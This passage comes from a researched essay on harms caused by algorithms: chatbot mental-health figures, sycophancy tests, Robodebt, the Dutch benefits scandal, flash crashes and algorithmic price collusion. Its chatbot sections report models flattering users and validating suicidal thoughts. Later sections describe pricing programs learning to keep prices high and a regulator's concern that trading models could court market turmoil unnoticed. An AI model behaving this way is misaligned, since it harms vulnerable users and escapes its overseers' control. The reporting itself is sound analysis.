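OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlapped.

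ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied that number by the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania and got 560,000 people a week. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning.

Both numbers are very uncertain, because software that looks for something rare makes many false alarms. Suppose that 400,000 users really have signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 80 percent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people. The total is 560,000, as in OpenAI's estimate, but more than 40 percent of it is error. (Only the total is real.)

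More importantly, these are counts of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. About 1.4 percent of American adults say that they made a suicide plan in the past year, and many of them use ChatGPT. Some will mention their plans to it even if it has no effect on them. A chatbot could also save a lonely person's life by urging him to call a helpline, or contribute to his death by agreeing that nobody would miss him. To measure the harm, researchers would have to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, or with a less flattering one.

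### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company, four of them over suicides.

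Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint was about GPT-4o's design in general.

Plaintiffs suing over feeds have struggled to establish what a ranking algorithm showed to whom. A chatbot conversation may be recorded word for word, and the company's own software writes the chatbot's replies, so Section 230, which covers only what users publish, may not protect chatbot companies. Even a full record cannot show what a person would have done without the chatbot.

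### Are newer chatbots less prone to flattery?

Some chatbots flatter their users by agreeing when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit wrongful agreement. The models wrongly agreed at rates from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with several of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom. The low rates show that a developer can nearly eliminate this kind of flattery, at least on this test.

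OpenAI's models have also improved at handling users in distress. Clinicians who compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, at OpenAI's request, found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers on psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the tests and the clinicians sometimes disagreed, but reductions this large probably reflect a real improvement.

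Personalization has the opposite effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed 34 percent of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14 percent for those who welcomed it.

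### How chatbots differ from feeds

Chatbots and feeds both rely on poor proxies and reach huge numbers of people, but a chatbot's answers are private. If a feed promotes a false claim, other users can reply to it, and researchers can collect the post with a browser extension. If a chatbot tells a man that his wife is plotting against him, nobody else sees it unless he shares the conversation. The chatbot can also tailor its answer to him, while a feed can only choose from existing posts.

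Social media feeds change what politicians and newspapers publish, and the effect lasts after the platform changes its ranking. A chatbot's answers don't come from outside publishers like these, so its maker can correct it faster. OpenAI replaced its flattering model less than a week after releasing it, whereas Facebook took almost two years to stop rewarding posts for angry emojis after a researcher warned about negative comments. This comparison is slightly too favorable to OpenAI, because its model flattered users so obviously that they posted screenshots of it as a joke. Milder flattery would attract fewer complaints and might last for years.

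### How large the harm could be

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is a "serious incident" if a chatbot led to it. A leading chatbot can also pose a systemic risk under that law, although the accompanying code of practice mentions harmful manipulation, not flattery. California's SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it would almost certainly not count suicides that followed separate conversations, even if the same faulty update had influenced all of them.

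About 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were about a tenth of humanity, so at the global rate roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Raising or lowering their risk by 1 percent would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. Researchers have not established whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk. Even if it doubled the risk, which no evidence suggests, it would take about 140 years to cause 10 million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe.

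Those 800 million users also match Grey and Segerie's threshold for the number of people affected, but most have suffered no serious harm. Poorer judgment could be a much more common harm than suicide. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person. If flattery makes many of them slower to apologize, the damage to friendships and families could be widespread, but most of it would be mild.

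## What happens when governments automate decisions about people?

A government that stops people's benefits, keeps their tax refunds or sends debt collectors is harder to ignore than an online post or a chatbot's advice. Several governments have let software start actions like these. Official inquiries into two of the worst cases, in Australia and the Netherlands, found that the software was only part of what went wrong.

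### How Robodebt invented debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme now known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. The software compared the two and sent people requests to explain any mismatch. If someone did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software divided their yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

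Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $100 before it falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| The 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
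| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software bills her for 90 percent of what she received.

Averaging income is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an economist who analyzed government data for the official inquiry, found that almost no recipients with earnings did, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Recipients who took part-time and casual work were the most likely to get a false debt. Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage them to take such work, Whiteford writes for Austaxpolicy.

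Averaging also had a legal flaw. A lawyer quoted by LSJ, a legal magazine, explains that officials had to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which a yearly total cannot establish. Staff had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other supporting evidence.

Automation made it practical to use the method on everyone. Staff had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The software also left recipients to do the checking. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain the debt and, for some periods, gave no phone number.

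The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It collected more than A$750 million of this.

### The warnings Australia ignored

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, knew of that department's advice, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services,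 intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of the scheme.

Others objected in public or in formal rulings. The member of parliament Andrew Wilkie took complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman from 2016. The New Daily (2024) reports that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times and later told the official inquiry that he had then lost his post. The government did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not use them. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but officials left its advice as a draft.

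The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid office, took the government to the Federal Court over a claim that she owed about A$2,750. When officials checked her actual pay, they found that she owed A$1.48. The government conceded the case in November 2019 and stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) reports that the commission also found the scheme had caused multiple suicides. The evidence suggested that there was very little welfare fraud, though ministers had spent years implying otherwise.

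The inquiries disagree about Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission rejected as "untrue" his evidence that officials had told him averaging was established practice, Goulburn Post reports. The anti-corruption commission cleared him of corruption in 2026 and said he had not realized the departments' advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face charges, because the commission cannot use their key admissions in a criminal court.

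The first class action paid victims about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds. After further evidence emerged, the claimants argued that this was unfairly low (Federal Court of Australia, 2025). In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that fixed payments should reach people between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Reuters puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which seems to include about A$1 billion in unpaid debts that the government canceled.

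### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to decide which claims to check. The model had learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims, but as Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the software did not show them why a claim's score was high.

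For several years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being foreign raised the score, as did having a low income. If officials had looked harder for errors in foreigners' claims, the model would have learned from the results, much as a predictive policing program learns from past patrols.

But a team of investigators, rather than the software, selected some of the families. The team targeted childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and sometimes, without examining each case, stopped the allowances of all the parents who used an agency. In 2014 it did this to more than 200 families at a single agency.

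The recovery rules turned small errors into ruinous debts. Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €12,000. The parents must pay the other €3,000 but can prove they paid only €2,500. A proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros. But under the tax authority's reading of the law, they had not met the conditions for the allowance, so they had to repay all €12,000. Three years of the same mistake would cost them €36,000. Some parents also could not get an affordable payment plan, because officials had labeled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

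The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the law had allowed smaller repayments.

Warnings had reached politicians long before. One member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, recalled in a debate that several colleagues had received an email in June 2014 about parents who had to repay €150,000. Sandra Palmen, then a government lawyer and now the minister in charge of compensation, was among the officials who warned early on that the tax authority was treating parents unjustly. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

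By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims (Palmen, 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418. The awards total about €1.8 billion, but the operation's budget is €11.3 billion because it also covers further damages, debts, support for children and former partners, and a staff of almost 1,900.

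The number of real victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognized parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had accepted parents' word that they never received a letter before losing their allowance, although it could have checked its own mailing records. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen calls this report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parents responded or how officials then treated them. She refuses to reassess everyone, so the true figure could be from about 24,000 families to more than 44,000.

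Compensation is also running late. The government wants to make an offer to every parent with further losses by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to settle at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years to settle. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

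Authorities took more than 2,000 children of parents affected by the scandal into care. Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that comparable families had children removed about as often, so the scandal may have caused few of these removals. Still, money cannot repair the harm to any family that lost a child because of it.

### Michigan's fraud detector and a hospital algorithm

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, in this case three months, and treated the resulting mismatch as evidence of dishonesty. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times their value. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

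The state later reviewed the accusations it had issued up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS generated without human involvement, 85 percent were wrong. (An earlier review of about 22,000 cases found that 93 percent were wrong.) Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were still wrong. Altogether the state had falsely accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. It refunded the money it had taken, and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

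The fourth case involves hospitals and insurers more than governments, but it isolates the algorithm's role unusually well. In "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations" (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that chose patients for extra care, such as visits from specialist nurses. The software's makers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict which patients would cost the most.

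Cost is a poor proxy for need when some people get less care than others. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the program, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

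The software did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would have changed nothing. The researchers faced no legal or political obstacles when they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the bias fell by 84 percent.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand. The decisions that mattered most were to use averaging without other evidence, to make recipients disprove their debts, and to continue after lawyers had objected. The algorithm mainly increased the scale of the harm. Clerks who averaged 20,000 incomes a year might have done about a fifth of the damage over the same period, and they might also have noticed that callers kept reporting the same problem.

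In the Netherlands, the model helped determine which families were checked, and the recovery rules determined how badly they were harmed. With proportionate rules, a high score would usually have led to some paperwork and a modest bill. If families had been checked at random under the old rules, some would still have gone bankrupt, but fewer of them would have been foreign. In 28 of the 31 rulings on individual complaints counted in Palmen's progress report, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found unlawful discrimination on grounds of race. These parents had chosen to complain, so the rulings do not show how common discrimination was among all families, and it could have come from officials as well as the model.

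Some of this harm is also hard to call unintended. No one seems to have wanted to bill people for money they did not owe, but a department that keeps using a method after receiving legal advice that it is unlawful has chosen to risk more false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reflects this in its 57 recommendations, most of which are about matters such as legal advice, the Ombudsman's powers and the duties of civil servants, though it also asked the government to publish its algorithms and consider a body to audit them.

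### Can human decisions be worse?

Defenders of automation can fairly compare it with the human decisions it replaces. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that it could cut the number of defendants who missed court by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing the number who missed court.

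The bail result comes from a simulation, and judges may care about things the algorithm ignored, but it is still good evidence that a carefully tested algorithm can beat experienced people at a well-defined prediction. Robodebt was not carefully tested. A trial on a few hundred people whose payslips were already on file would have exposed the error before the first letter went out.

A human error also usually reaches fewer people than a software error. A harsh judge harms only the people who come before him, while widely used software repeats its mistakes wherever it is used (the problem of algorithmic monoculture). But when Dutch judges all followed the same harsh precedent, they all made the same mistake, as shared software would have.

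### Why the harm stayed within limits

Robodebt could affect only people who had claimed certain benefits in one country. They learned from a letter that they had a problem. The department had their names and the amount of each debt, so it could refund them once it lost in court. Nobody could compile a similar list of people made angrier by a social media feed.

The first limit would disappear if many governments bought the same system. MiDAS made about 44,000 false accusations in Michigan, which has 3 percent of the American population. At the same rate, using it in every state would have produced about 1.4 million. Buying different software would not fully prevent the problem, because Michigan and Australia arrived at much the same bad shortcut independently.

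When the hospital algorithm passes over a patient, the patient gets no letter, does not know about the harm, and has nothing to appeal. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that such software covers about 200 million Americans a year. The bias came to light only because the researchers had unusual access to one hospital's data.

Damage can also spread between agencies that share records. The Dutch tax authority kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, often without good reason, and passed some of the information to other public bodies. If a false fraud label affects a person's benefits, loans and job applications, correcting it at one agency may not be enough.

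Courts are the least certain limit. The Federal Court could end Robodebt because the scheme was unlawful. If parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, the arithmetic would have been just as wrong, but Amato would probably have lost. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court contributed to the harm until 2019. A government that controlled its judges, or wanted to impoverish a minority, could use the same software for as long as it liked.

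### How the cases compare with the thresholds

None of the four cases would meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to about US$1.1 billion, slightly more than the law's financial threshold, but they were not property damage from a single incident, and the scheme did not involve a frontier model. Nobody has established how many people the scheme killed. Officials told the Australian Senate that 2,030 people had died after receiving a letter between July 2016 and October 2018, but they gave no causes of death, and many of these people would have died anyway.

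The EU's AI Act fits the Dutch case better. Unlawful discrimination by a machine learning model that screens benefit claims could count as a "serious incident" today. A European copy of Robodebt might fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. This gap matters because the simplest of these algorithms did some of the worst damage. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and would not apply to any of the four.

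All these cases are far below academic thresholds for catastrophe. If every country had its own Robodebt, with the same effects per person, governments would pursue roughly 130 million people for about US$360 billion, since the world has about 320 times as many people as Australia had then. Even if every false debt counts as serious harm, the number of people affected would be a sixth of Grey and Segerie's threshold of 800 million. The money would be less than 4 percent of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion. For the worldwide version to reach their figure of 10 million deaths, the original scheme would have had to kill about 31,000 Australians.

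## Can trading and pricing algorithms damage whole economies?

Unlike Robodebt's software, which did its damage alone, programs that trade shares or set prices respond to one another, so two sensible rules can combine to produce absurd results. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched the price of a textbook about flies climb past $23 million on Amazon. One seller's software kept setting its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, possibly because the rival had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 percent, which would take a $50 book past $23 million in 55 rounds.

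Nobody bought the book at that price. In a stock market, programs can lose real money before anyone notices.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what happened next. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their report.

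The trouble started in Chicago with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its software was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had used a mixture of manual orders and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

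The rule used trading volume as a proxy for willing buyers. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next would be 1,800. If other firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000 a minute, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new investor had arrived. High-frequency trading firms, which use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much, did something like this.

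| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency firms are among the first buyers and accumulate about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-mini falls about 3 percent, and the sell program speeds up as volume rises. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price drops another 1.7 percent. |
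| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon climbs. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

Just before the pause, the E-mini market had less than 1 percent of the buy orders it had held that morning. Meanwhile, traders had spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures in Chicago and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programs that stopped trading automatically after a large price move, so that staff could check for bad data. This was prudent for each firm, but many stopped at once.

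Orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholders far from the market price that firms posted because they were required to always quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and returned to $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, but they let sales at half price stand.

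### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume (Misunderstood Finance, 2010). *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2016) gives this objection some support. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated from ordinary trading data that a sale of this size should have lowered prices by about 0.6 percent, whereas prices fell by 5.1 percent. They suspect the speed of the selling explains the difference. But the fund sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising. Rapid selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash without a shortage of buyers.

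*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency firms, an obvious suspect, traded much the same way during the crash as before it. These firms and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The official report drew on an early version of this research, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

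Menkveld (2017) puts more weight on the traders who normally link markets by buying in one and selling in another. When that link weakens, a large seller in Chicago can reach only the buyers there.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with "spoofing", which means placing large orders and canceling them before anybody can accept them. The CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused it, because orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish that he caused the crash. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention.

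Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in a popular index fund had been arriving later and later, and prices recovered soon after the system began labeling them as late. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The regulators did not think delayed data was the main cause of the crash, and the researchers called their finding preliminary.

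### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Share prices took nearly two years to pass their earlier peak, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors follow a computer model to sell as the market falls.

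In a simplified example, a fund has $100 million and wants never to drop below $80 million, so it keeps three times its $20 million cushion in shares, or $60 million, and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $94 million and its cushion is $14 million. It should now hold $42 million in shares, but it has $54 million, so it sells $12 million. This is a reasonable precaution for one fund, but if hundreds of funds do it, their sales push prices down, and the lower prices trigger more sales.

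On the day of the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers made about 40 percent of futures sales, excluding those by market makers (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who developed the strategy, argued that the insurers had sold only 0.2 percent of the value of American shares, which seemed far too little to lower prices by a fifth. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the sales should be compared with normal daily trading instead. They then predict a fall of about 17 percent, roughly half the 32 percent they measured.

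Other evidence weakens the case against portfolio insurers. The CFTC (1988) treated the supposed cascade of sales as at most a brief adjustment caused by a general fall in prices. The economist Richard Roll pointed out that markets fell around the world, including in countries with little computerized trading. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American crash without being its only cause.

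People had foreseen this side effect. A week earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported fears that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks", and on the day itself academics were holding a conference about the danger. But a fund that gave up its insurance would have lost its own protection and barely reduced the risk to the market.

The greater danger came the next day, when investors who had lost money on futures had to pay what they owed. Their bills were about ten times the usual size, and the banks that normally lent them the money were nervous. The Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply cash, and its officials phoned the big New York banks to urge them to keep lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, up from the usual $200 million to $400 million. No recession followed. Carlson thinks that if the banks had refused to lend,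 some firms could not have paid and trading would probably have been severely disrupted.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, suffered a simple software malfunction on August 1, 2012. Five days earlier, it had begun installing new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when an order had been filled. The new software reused a signal that had once activated this old code.

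Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. After the open, the forgotten code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. In 45 minutes Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

The mistake moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, but it did not start a general panic. Knight's owners bore most of the loss. The firm came close to bankruptcy and merged with a competitor the next year. It also paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A second technician could have prevented all of this by checking the installation. The flash crash has no such simple remedy, because most of the programs involved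 were working as instructed.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software can do harm without causing a market crash. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to keep prices high, and the law usually requires evidence of an agreement. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether software could keep prices high without an agreement by putting two pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

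Each program used a method called Q-learning. It kept a table that estimated how much profit each of 15 prices would eventually bring, depending on what both firms had charged in the last round. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged. In the researchers' main example, the rule was:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

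The 0.95 means the program gives profit in the next round almost as much weight as profit now. At first it often tries prices at random, then gradually settles on those with the highest estimates.

To measure the outcome, the researchers used this ratio:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 percent means full competition, and 100 percent means the two firms earn as much as a monopoly would. In the main example, each product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each, while firms in a cartel would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. The programs reached a profit gain of 85 percent, earning about 0.32 each. The average gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

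The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. This retaliation usually made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from cheating.

Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, so a shop that changed its prices every minute would need 19 months, during which costs and competitors would change. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also found that prices ended up much closer to competitive levels when programs worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not tried. But Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing programs built on the language model GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds, so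 slow learning may not protect customers for long.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In the 2020 version of their paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9 percent after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. Where two stations faced only each other, margins rose 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, a 28 percent increase adds about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank.

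The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted prices, so they probably misclassified some. But stations without competitors did not gain, which suggests the software did more than help stations judge demand. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

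The American dispute over RealPage involves something closer to an ordinary cartel. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their rents and vacancies and that it used the data to push rents up. RealPage says landlords are free to ignore its recommendations. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023.

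In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department, subject to a judge's approval. The company would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, train its models only on data at least a year old, and accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal did not resolve separate cases brought by states. Dozens of landlords had already agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million. Neither deal required a court to decide whether the software had raised rents. Rules about shared data also wouldn't affect programs like Calvano's, which did not share data.

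### What regulators fear from AI traders

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms rely on similar models, has already caused losses in finance. In August 2007 several hedge funds that chose shares by computer and traded with borrowed money lost heavily within a few days, although the market as a whole hardly moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the price of shares that other funds also held and led those funds to sell too.

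The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that shared AI models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing", as quoted by Investment Executive. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits when markets are in trouble, and then act to make trouble more likely, without its managers intending or noticing this.

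These warnings are about what could happen, and the regulators have little data on how firms use AI. According to A-Team Insight, an October 2025 report listed algorithmic trading and correlated behavior among the subjects the FSB still had to examine more deeply. By June 2026, the FSB's main concern about the most advanced models was cyberattacks (MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026)).

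On August 31, 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies (Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026)). InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* identifies three concerns in his letter: heavy investment in a small number of connected AI companies, traders' growing use of borrowed money, and many countries' lack of rules for handling frontier models. A collapse in AI companies' share prices could do great harm, but as a failed investment boom rather than a side effect of trading software. Borrowing is more relevant to trading algorithms, because a trader in debt may have to sell when prices fall, regardless of his model's output.

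The FSB has since finalized 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, though its decisions are not binding. Firms also have their own reason to avoid copying each other, since a trading signal that everybody uses soon stops making money. But models that behave differently on ordinary days may still all sell in a crisis.

### Whether circuit breakers would hold

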